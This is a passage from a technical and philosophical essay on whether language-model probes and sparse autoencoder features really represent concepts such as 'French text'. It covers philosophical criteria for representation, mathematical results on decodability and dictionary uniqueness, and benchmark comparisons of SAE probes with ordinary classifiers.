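The same doubt arises about which information the probe has found. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a Llama model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the researchers negated the statements, when accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Yetman argues that such probes still find information about truth, if indirectly, just as V1 responds directly to patterns of light on the retina but the brain goes on to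 process its activity as information about objects. That's a fair point, but V1's activity is informative about objects *for the brain* because of that later processing, and a probe doesn't show how the model later processes its activations.

### Four conditions

Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state to represent something, though perhaps not all necessary:

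1. Information: the state carries information about the thing.
2. Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
3. Behavior: exploiting it enables the system's robust behavior in relation to the thing.
4. Role: the state is part of the causal mechanism behind that behavior.

For a feature labelled "French text", a good AUROC on French and English texts would meet the information condition.

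Exploitability is a slightly stronger condition than carrying information, because the system must also be able to use the information. Yetman's running example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but would not be exploitable by someone who could only use it to soak up spilled milk. For language models, Yetman accepts the success of a small linear probe as evidence of exploitability, because the model's later layers are far more complex than a probe and should be able to use information that the probe can use. A sparse feature's score is about as simple as a probe's, so the same argument applies to it.

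The behavior condition concerns what the model does with French. The behavior is "robust" if it survives small changes, so the model should continue a French text in French whether the text is a recipe, a legal notice or a badly spelled text message. Good performance alone doesn't show that the model represents the language. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school might have used a map, tried every street or kept turning right. A model might similarly continue a French sentence from local word patterns, with no internal state that stands for the language of the text.

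To test the feature's role, a researcher has to change it. Lowering the score halfway through a French paragraph should make the model's French worse without affecting its arithmetic. Yetman's best example comes from the Othello model, where researchers altered an activation so that a probe's reading of one square changed from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The role condition also prevents a state from counting as a representation of everything it correlates with. The Toronto map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent them, because drivers don't use that information.

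Yetman writes that the Claude 3 Sonnet features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, "appear to satisfy all four conditions". This seems too generous. Raising the bridge feature far beyond its normal range changed the model's answers, but that doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it discusses the bridge in ordinary conversation. Turning the feature off and asking about the bridge would be a more relevant test, although a null result would be ambiguous because another part of the model might do the same job. Yetman compares this redundancy to a house that lightning and a grease fire set alight at the same moment, so that preventing only one of them would not have saved it.

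Hu and colleagues divide the later steps more finely. Their starting point, Principle 0, is that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how the researcher measured it. They add five more principles:

- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis (Principle 1).
- Distinguish represented information from information that the computation uses (Principle 2).
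- Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does (Principle 3).
- Work out how the components depend on one another (Principle 4).
- Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the choice of unit (Principle 5).

Principle 1 poses a problem for anyone hoping to find a single "French" feature. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them, and a model might likewise spread a concept over many features. Zebra finches illustrate Principle 3. Briefly silencing one brain region stops a finch singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, so it exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. If a model's French gets much worse when a researcher removes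 a feature, the feature might signal that the text is French, or its removal might only disrupt later layers. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher has to predict, before removing the feature, what should change and what should not.

For Principle 4, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that mice use to plan movements, which has a left and a right half. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. The halves evidently back each other up, which silencing only one could not have shown.

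### When a "French text" feature responds to English

Many philosophers also hold that a state is a representation only if it can be wrong, as a map can show a street that isn't there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that information, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, is factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that a text is French only if the text is French. If representing were the same as carrying information in that sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information doesn't have this problem because it is an average over many texts, but for the same reason it doesn't determine whether a state is right or wrong about any one of them.

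Suppose the "French text" feature is strongly active on the English sentence "The maître d' recommended the crème brûlée". Either the feature is misrepresenting the sentence or its label is inaccurate, and the score can't show which. A researcher can always avoid counting the activation as an error by widening the label to "French text, or English text with French words in it". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If the researcher widens the label after every unexpected activation, the feature can never be wrong, and the label is again only shorthand.

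In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) argues that whether activations represent a property depends on what the rest of the model does with them. Harding's three criteria are that activations carry information about the property, that the model uses this information for a task, and that an activation can misrepresent the property. To illustrate the third, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to alter the activation until probes for part of speech read "noun", while probes for other properties give roughly the same readings as before. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the activations carry no information about parts of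 speech, the model isn't misrepresenting them, because it has no representation of that property.

The same test would work for the crème brûlée sentence. If the model was about to continue in French, and lowering the feature makes it continue in English, then the feature was in error and we can keep its label. If the model was already writing sensible English, and lowering the feature makes it misspell the next French dish on the menu, then the feature was useful and "French words" would be a better label. If lowering the feature changes nothing, the test supports neither conclusion.

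The sparse autoencoder may also be at fault. Its encoder is not part of the language model, and the model never receives the score. Interference from an overlapping direction could raise the score on a sentence that the model processes as English throughout. The researcher's instrument would then have caused the false alarm, so it would be wrong to say that the model misrepresented the text.

Harding's test also needs a standard for what counts as a better output. One candidate comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties what a state represents to "task functions", behaviors that learning or selection has stabilized. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a state that helps it predict French words after French text would be in error when it makes French words too likely after English text. Harding points out that this standard is hard to apply because models go through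 several stages of training with different objectives, and people then ask them to do tasks they weren't trained for.

If French language and French subject matter nearly always occurred together in the training data, an intervention might be unable to change one without the other. Harding accepts that there could then be no fact about which of the two the model represents.

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion altogether, using the example of drivers with maps. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about every other street, and a driver who holds the compass backwards will get lost even with a perfect map. The first case is a real problem for Harding's test, which would miss the map's errors because correcting the side streets would not improve the trip. But Yetman is still assuming that the map has errors. A feature's label also needs some standard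 of error, particularly in safety work, where a developer who monitors a "deception" feature has to know which of its alarms are false.

### Whether there is any further fact

Perhaps there is no fact about what a feature represents beyond the interpretation people find useful. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a similar view about the brain. She argues that a scientific theory describes the computation, and that what the internal states are "about" is a gloss scientists add.

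Language models make Egan's view attractive. Every step from prompt to output is arithmetic that a researcher can record without using the word "French". The label is still useful, because "the model treats this text as French" sums up the model's behavior on thousands of texts in a way that a list of weights doesn't. Shea makes a similar point about a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder by many different routes. One explanation that mentions the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers all the routes, while a purely neural account would need a different explanation for each. Someone who shares Egan's view can accept that this is a reason to use such labels while denying that it reveals any further fact. Harding mentions a harsher possibility, an "error theory" on which talk of models representing language is misleading.

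Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies object that scientists can't add content afterwards as a gloss, because they need it at the start to find the relevant neural signals. They look for activity that correlates with whatever they take the content to be. Egan agrees, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that the search requires an experimental variable such as a feature of the stimulus. The objection has some force for linear probes, since concept labels determine which direction a probe finds. It has much less force for sparse autoencoders, because people name their features only after training, as they would when adding a gloss.

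Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes the realist side and argues that content sometimes belongs to the theory itself and can help causally explain how a system works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to refer to real entities within the model. Egan's supporters could meet that requirement, because a direction in activation space is real and so are the effects of changing it. They would only deny that it is an additional fact that the direction is *about French*.

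Much of the research can go ahead without settling whether a feature's label is only a gloss. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery discuss their survey of neuroscientists and psychologists, who seemed unsure which brain activity counts as representation. Respondents gave fairly definite answers about whether a brain area *responds to* a stimulus, but answered nearer the middle of the scale when asked whether it *represents* the stimulus. Someone who regards labels as a gloss still needs grounds for preferring one label to another, and the obvious grounds are how well each label predicts the feature's response to new texts and the effects of changing the feature. A realist would run the same experiments. The two would disagree if no experiment could determine whether a feature tracks French language or French subject matter. A realist could still hold that one label is correct,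 whereas someone who shares Egan's view would use whichever is more convenient.

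## Mathematical results on what decodability implies

Algebra can show what follows from decodability without settling what a representation is. A score can predict a concept label perfectly without measuring the concept, and a model can encode a concept linearly even when every linear probe for it fails. Under some conditions, only one sparse dictionary fits a model's activations.

### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

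Klein gives a short example. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance attribute, which is a different attribute that may be correlated with the target in the data. In restaurant reviews, $T$ could be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, and $N$ could be 1 if the reviewer liked the food. Now compare two scores:

| Review | $T$ | $N$ | $s_1 = T$ | $s_2 = T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
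| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under $s_2$, every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if the food gets better and the service stays the same, $s_1$ doesn't change and $s_2$ rises by 0.5. Any weight on $N$ between 0 and 1 would also give an AUROC of 1, because a perfect AUROC only requires every positive example to score above every negative one and doesn't limit how much scores differ within each group.

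A cut-off at 0.75 still turns $s_2$ into a perfect detector of praise for the service. But suppose two restaurants have equally good service, and half of each restaurant's reviews praise it. If 80% of the first restaurant's reviews and 20% of the second's praise the food, their average $s_2$ scores would be 0.9 and 0.6. Someone comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that the first restaurant has better service.

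If the two attributes are correlated, the contamination can be much worse without noticeably lowering the AUROC. Suppose the weight on $N$ is now 1.5, so that food affects the score more than service does. Suppose also that 90% of the reviews that praise the service praise the food, and only 10% of the others do. The score then misorders a pair only if the positive review is among the 10% with bad food and the negative one is among the 10% with good food. That happens in 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. A score that ignored the service, $s = N$, would still reach 0.90. More reviews from the same source wouldn't reveal the contamination, because they would have the same correlation. Klein also found mixtures of this kind in trained probes.

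### Why the full set of features decodes so well

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error $e$:

$$x = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i + e$$

Take any linear probe on the activations, with weights $w$. Multiplying through by $w$ gives

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is a weighted sum of the feature scores, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on feature $i$. A linear probe on the features can therefore reproduce the original probe's output except for $w \cdot e$. If that term is too small to move any example across the cut-off, the two probes classify every example identically.

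This is true whatever the probe detects and whatever the individual features respond to. It is therefore fairly unsurprising that Moustafa and colleagues found that many SAE features together detected lies about as well as the original activations. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a similar test on eight classification tasks. Probes that read all 16,384 features of a standard SAE averaged 93.69% accuracy, and probes on a fine-tuned version averaged 93.71%. The paper appropriately presents this as a sanity check and doesn't claim that the new version is more interpretable.

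Decoding from one feature or a few is more informative, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) demonstrates this by rotating the scores of a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty. Suppose that $z_1$ is 1 for French texts, $z_2$ is 1 for recipes, and both are otherwise 0. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

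If the dictionary directions rotate to match, every reconstruction stays the same. A probe that reads both scores also loses no information, since subtracting $z_2'$ from $z_1'$ recovers $z_1$ up to a constant factor. But $z_1'$ has the same value for a French poem and an English recipe. If the four kinds of text are equally common, its AUROC for French is 0.875, whereas the AUROC of $z_1$ was 1. So when a single feature predicts a label well, that is evidence about how this dictionary divides up the information, but the feature could still be contaminated in the way $s_2$ is.

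The error term is sometimes harmless. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) explain in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that if the active features have the scores that best reconstruct a given activation, the error is at right angles to all of their directions. Then $w \cdot e$ is zero for any $w$ that is a combination of those directions. But real encoders only approximate the best scores, and $w$ may not be such a combination. In the extreme case, $w$ is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary, so each $w \cdot d_i$ is zero and the probe's whole signal is in the error.

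An SAE is most at risk of losing concepts that account for little of the variance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the reconstruction loss measures squared distance and doesn't directly measure whether a label remains predictable. If the activations have a total variance of 1,000 and a concept contributes 1, an SAE could drop the concept and still explain 99.9% of the variance.

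The sparsity penalty adds to the risk. Suppose a concept adds an amount $c$ to an activation, along a direction of length 1 at right angles to the other active ones. For a feature with that direction, the relevant part of the training loss is

$$(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest when $z = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the best available score is zero and the SAE leaves the concept in the error.

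A high explained-variance figure can hide large losses of this kind. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduced nearly perfectly, and they left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict a large part of the error, so the error is not just noise.

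Decoding from all the features is therefore most useful when it fails. If a concept is easy to decode from the activations but hard to decode from the features, the SAE has probably lost it, or there were too few examples to train a probe on so many features. Even when decoding succeeds, the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, may process a reconstruction differently from the original activations.

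### Activations usually identify the whole prompt

A more powerful decoder can recover much more information than a linear probe. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models are almost surely injective, meaning that they give different prompts different activations at the last token.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability 0 of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore give them different activations with probability 1, and the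 paper shows that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same activation. An algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time used GPT-2 Small's activations at every position to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

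An unrestricted decoder can therefore recover anything the prompt determines. It could reconstruct the prompt from the activation, then check whether the number of letters is even or run a separate sentiment classifier on it. In terms of mutual information, $I(F;X) = H(F)$ for every such property $F$, where $X$ is the activation. The theorem holds even for a model with random weights that has learned nothing, so an unrestricted decoder's success is no evidence about what a model has learned. As Nikolaou and colleagues note, when a weaker decoder fails, that doesn't show that the information is missing.

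The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, although the researchers also found no collisions in models with heavily rounded weights. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only over actual inputs, since several of their internal operations can map different vectors to the same result. The theorem also doesn't extend to an SAE's features, because the SAE discards the error, so two different activations could have the same scores. Some properties are not in the prompt. Whether a user is lying about their age, for example, may depend on facts that the text doesn't contain.

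Restricting the decoder to a linear probe reduces its power but still leaves plenty. To fit labels $y_j$ of +1 or −1 on $d + 1$ examples, the probe has to satisfy

$$w \cdot x_j + b = y_j \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d+1$$

These are $d + 1$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns, namely the $d$ weights and the constant. They always have a solution if the points are in general position, meaning that no flat surface of dimension $d - 1$ contains them all. In two dimensions, a straight line can split three points in any way if they don't all lie on one line. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe can perfectly fit labels assigned by coin flip to 4,097 texts.

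A probe's accuracy on its training examples may therefore mean nothing, so researchers test it on examples they held back. A probe trained on labels chosen by coin flip would get about half of those right.

### Linear encoding without linear recovery

A linear probe can also fail on concepts that a model encodes linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that writers often treat as the same. A model encodes concepts *linearly* if the linear representation hypothesis holds for them, meaning that the activation is $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the concept directions and $z$ contains their strengths. The concepts are linearly *recoverable* if each one's strength can be computed as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linearly encoded concepts may not be linearly recoverable.

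For example, suppose concepts A, B and C have directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)$, and exactly one is active at a time, with a strength between 1 and 3. Concept C at strength 1.5 gives the activation (1.5, 1.5), which is the midpoint between A at strength 3, (3, 0), and B at strength 3, (0, 3). A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so any cut-off that excludes both A and B also excludes C. No linear probe can therefore detect C reliably, but a simple nonlinear rule can, since C is active exactly when both entries are positive.

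A standard SAE feature has the same problem, because ReLU only adds a cut-off. A design that keeps only the largest score can do better if each concept has a feature that projects the input onto the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. At (3, 0), A's feature scores 3 and C's scores 2.1, so the design keeps A's. At (1.5, 1.5), C's feature still scores 2.1 but A's and B's score only 1.5, so it keeps C's.

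Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions linear recovery needs. Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$. Leakage from the other active concepts can then add up to almost $k\mu$, so keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires a $\mu$ of about $\varepsilon/k$. The largest overlap between any two of $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{\log m / d}$, so on the order of $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues also proved that no arrangement of directions allows linear recovery with far fewer dimensions. Nonlinear methods, which search for a sparse combination of directions that adds up to the activation, need many fewer dimensions, and the number grows roughly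 in proportion to $k$.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once:

$$\text{nonlinear:}\quad k \ln\frac{m}{k} = 100 \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 920$$

$$\text{linear:}\quad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} = \frac{10{,}000}{\ln 100} \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 20{,}000$$

An activation with 4,096 entries falls between the two figures, but the calculation sets the unknown constants to one and ignores the allowed error, so neither figure is a real threshold. The main lower bound for linear recovery doesn't strictly apply here, because its conditions would require an allowed error above 2.2 when strengths never exceed 1. Garg and colleagues state a similar bound for concepts that are either present or absent, and the example meets its condition. The growth rates are more informative than the totals. With 200 active concepts, the first figure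 rises to about 1,700 and the second to about 64,000.

Linear probes can also fail on a trained network that has learned its task. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97. Its nonlinear output stage reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

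Saurez and colleagues use this result to explain why linear probes usually work on language models. An ordinary model's output stage is linear, so any information it uses directly to choose the next token must be linearly decodable by then. The argument is convincing for the last layer but weaker for earlier ones, where the model can still process information nonlinearly. A linear probe's failure at an earlier layer is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

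Nonlinear recovery needs a good dictionary, and SAEs may not provide one. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions for artificial data, a search run separately on each activation found the active concepts almost perfectly, including in combinations missing from the training data. The same search did much worse with the directions an SAE had learned, so a better encoder would not have fixed the problem. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a search with a separately learned dictionary beat top-$K$ SAEs on all eight classification data sets tested.

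### When only one dictionary fits

For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$x = Az = (AM)(M^{-1}z)$$

so the dictionary $AM$ with scores $M^{-1}z$ explains the activations exactly as well as $A$ with $z$. The rotation of the "French" and "recipe" scores was an example. Without some further requirement there are infinitely many dictionaries to choose from, and nothing in the activations favors any of them.

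Sparsity rules out most of the alternatives. If only two of a thousand scores are nonzero, multiplying by a typical $M^{-1}$ makes nearly all of them nonzero. Changing the order of the features, or doubling a direction and halving its score, leaves the number of active features unchanged, so sparsity doesn't determine the features' order or scale.

Suppose first that the dictionary is known. If at most $k$ scores are nonzero and every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, each activation has a unique set of scores. Two different sets of scores $z$ and $z'$ with the same activation would give $A(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, some set of $2k$ directions would then be linearly dependent. In the example of three concepts in two dimensions, the scores are unique when only one concept is active at a time, because any two of the directions are independent.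 They are not unique when two can be active together, since concepts A and B at strength 1 give (1, 1), the same activation as concept C at strength 1.

Learning the dictionary itself is harder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that guarantee a unique dictionary if the data are sparse and varied enough. Variety matters because if two concepts always occur together in the same proportion, the data determine only the sum of their directions.

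Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend uniqueness to dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" directions, that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variation in strength, and that the directions don't overlap too much. They prove that no equally well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and that any such dictionary with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least $2K$. They compare this to inventing a word for "tree next to a sidewalk". The word saves space if the two always occur together, but describing a tree on its own then also takes a word for "no sidewalk".

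They also prove that an SAE with $m$ features, fewer than the number of atoms, can still recover the most common atoms if its loss is close to the lowest possible and it uses the right sparsity. The guarantee covers an atom if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, this covers on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, or about a thousand for a million features if the constant is ignored. Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as fairly weak, and the SAEs in their simulations recovered far more atoms.

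The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This is encouraging for the theory, though features could also persist if its assumptions were only roughly true.

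Uniqueness partly breaks down when one concept includes another. Suppose every text that activates "dog" also activates "animal". Write $p$ for the parent concept, "animal", and $q$ for the child, "dog". For any positive $\lambda$ (which here has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty),

$$z_p a_p + z_q a_q = (z_p + \lambda z_q)\,a_p + z_q\,(a_q - \lambda a_p)$$

Both sides give the same activation, with the same features active on the same texts. But on the right-hand side, the "animal" score also rises with the strength of "dog", so it has the same form as $T + 0.5N$. The activations may therefore determine *which* texts the "animal" feature responds to, but not how strongly it should respond to each.

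### Matching a feature to a human concept

Even a unique dictionary might not consist of concepts that people use. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask how closely the set of inputs that activates a feature, or several features at once, matches it. They define three grades:

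- Detection: the feature is active on every example of the concept. A feature that is always active passes for every concept.
- Separation: the feature is also inactive on every other input in the data.
- Approximation: the whole region of activation space where the feature is active matches the concept, including parts of the region where there are no data, up to a stated error.

A single ReLU feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can. Several features that must all be active together can separate a concept even when other inputs surround it on all sides, provided none of those inputs lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of its examples. In the three-concept example, one feature could be active when the first entry is positive (A and C) and another when the second entry is positive (B and C). Only C activates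 both, although neither feature should be labeled "C". Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which suitable features can exist, but training may not find them.

Even a feature that separates a concept perfectly may not measure it. Subtracting 0.75 from $s_2$ and applying ReLU produces a feature that is active on exactly the reviews that praise the service. Among these reviews, however, its score still depends on the food, and is 0.25 when the food was bad and 0.75 when it was good.

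Real features often fail to meet even this standard. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that identify a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective feature among those active on at least 70% of tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such features respond to something like "this letter near the start". A rule they tried for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

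## Benchmark tests with concept labels, and how the labels mislead

Researchers often check a feature's name against texts that people have labelled. If the feature's score is high on texts labelled "French" and low on the rest, "French text" looks like a good name. Such tests have now been run on hundreds of SAEs and more than a hundred concepts. The results are informative about decodability, but a feature can match the labels for reasons that have little to do with the concept, or fail to match them because the labels are flawed.

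### Sparse probing

The usual test is sparse probing, which has five steps:

1. Take a set of texts labelled as having or lacking a concept, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run each text through the language model and put the activation at its last token through the SAE's encoder, which gives thousands of scores per text. (Some versions combine the scores from all the tokens.)
3. For each feature, compare its average score on the positive and negative training texts, and keep the $k$ features with the largest differences.
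4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from those $k$ scores.
5. Measure its AUROC or accuracy on the texts set aside.

In symbols, step 3 ranks the features by

$$D_i = \left|\,\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}\right|$$

where $\bar z_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar z_i^{\,-}$ are feature $i$'s average scores on the positive and negative texts. The value of $k$ matters a lot. A probe that reads every feature mostly tests how well the SAE reconstructs activations, whereas a probe with $k = 1$ tests a single feature. The ranking can also pick the wrong feature, because it ignores how much the scores vary. A feature that averages 30 on French texts and 20 on English ones, with a wide spread, has a $D_i$ of 10. It would beat a feature that always scores 2 on French and 0 on English, although the second one separates the languages perfectly.

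Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made sparse probing one of eight tests in *SAEBench*, which became the standard suite for comparing SAEs. They ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They probed with $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 features and concentrated on $k$ = 1, because a dictionary with one feature per concept would be easiest for people to interpret. The labels include a person's profession, the language of a text and the topic of a news story.

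SAE features did clearly better than single entries of the activation. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, single entries gave an accuracy of only 0.65, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that one public SAE for the same layer averaged 0.72 with one feature and 0.85 with five. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the whole distribution of a unit's scores between labelled concepts. SAE features kept the concepts further apart than the model's own neurons did.

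The test is worse at distinguishing one SAE from another. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell within a narrow range across dictionary designs and sizes. Rerunning the one-feature test on the same SAE with a new random seed also changes the score, so a difference of less than about 0.035 between two SAEs means little.

### A comparison with ordinary classifiers

Single neurons are a weak standard, because a competent practitioner wouldn't rely on one to detect a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with the methods such a practitioner would use. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic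 regression and a small neural network, directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They also trained logistic regressions on up to 128 SAE features.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then tested only that one. This avoided inflating the SAEs' results by trying many of them and reporting the best test score. They ran the procedure once with only ordinary classifiers and once with SAE probes added as options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

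They had expected SAEs to do better when training data is poor. If a dictionary already contains a feature for the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, while an ordinary classifier has to work out thousands of weights. So they tried four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with positives making up from 5% to 95% of the examples.
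- Noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted inputs, where the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

SAE probes gave no consistent gain in any of the conditions, and on shifted inputs they often did worse than logistic regression. Results for the first three conditions were similar on a Llama model.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE features, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. Their SAE probes beat the ordinary classifiers on only 2.2% of tasks when both read just the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest score anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

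These results count against using SAE features as detectors. They are weaker evidence about whether a feature measures its concept, because logistic regression uses anything that predicts the label. A feature that responded only to sentiment could lose to a probe that also used the length of the review. The failure with scarce data does count against the idea that dictionaries contain the concepts people label, but it is only moderate evidence, since Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true representations might have given only a mild advantage.

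### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think SAEs were tested on the wrong kind of task. SAEs underperform when someone names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or make the model express it, but they have done well when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

Their main example is a project by Rajiv Movva and others on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, found the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

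Peng and colleagues also argue that SAEs lose at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This is a good explanation when training data is plentiful, but a weaker one when data is scarce, because a handful of relevant features could then have made up for the lost information.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful for interpreting feature labels. Once a researcher has the hypothesis about protests, they can mark every headline directly for whether it mentions one and check the link with clicks. As Peng and colleagues note, the researcher no longer needs the feature's scores. Even if the feature misses a third of the headlines about protests, the check is unaffected. So a feature can be a valuable source of ideas without measuring the concept in its label, and success at discovery is not evidence that it measures that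 concept. A developer who monitors a "deception" feature, by contrast, knows the concept in advance and depends on the feature's score.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite increasingly positive results, especially when cost matters. Newer designs have also made some progress on sparse probing. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes one that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's labelled data sets at both layers tested, but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. A method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), designed to learn similar dictionaries across repeated training runs, performed close to the strongest SAEs on the same tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* grouped the 113 tasks into 60 families of concepts and found that its new training loss helped on 29 of the 60 families, about what chance would give. These studies mostly compare sparse dictionaries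 with each other, so they don't overturn the result that ordinary classifiers detect known concepts at least as well as SAEs do.

### Wrong labels

All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUROC of 0.76 that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. When they read the sentences where the feature and the labels disagreed, the feature often seemed right. For example, CoLA had labelled "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

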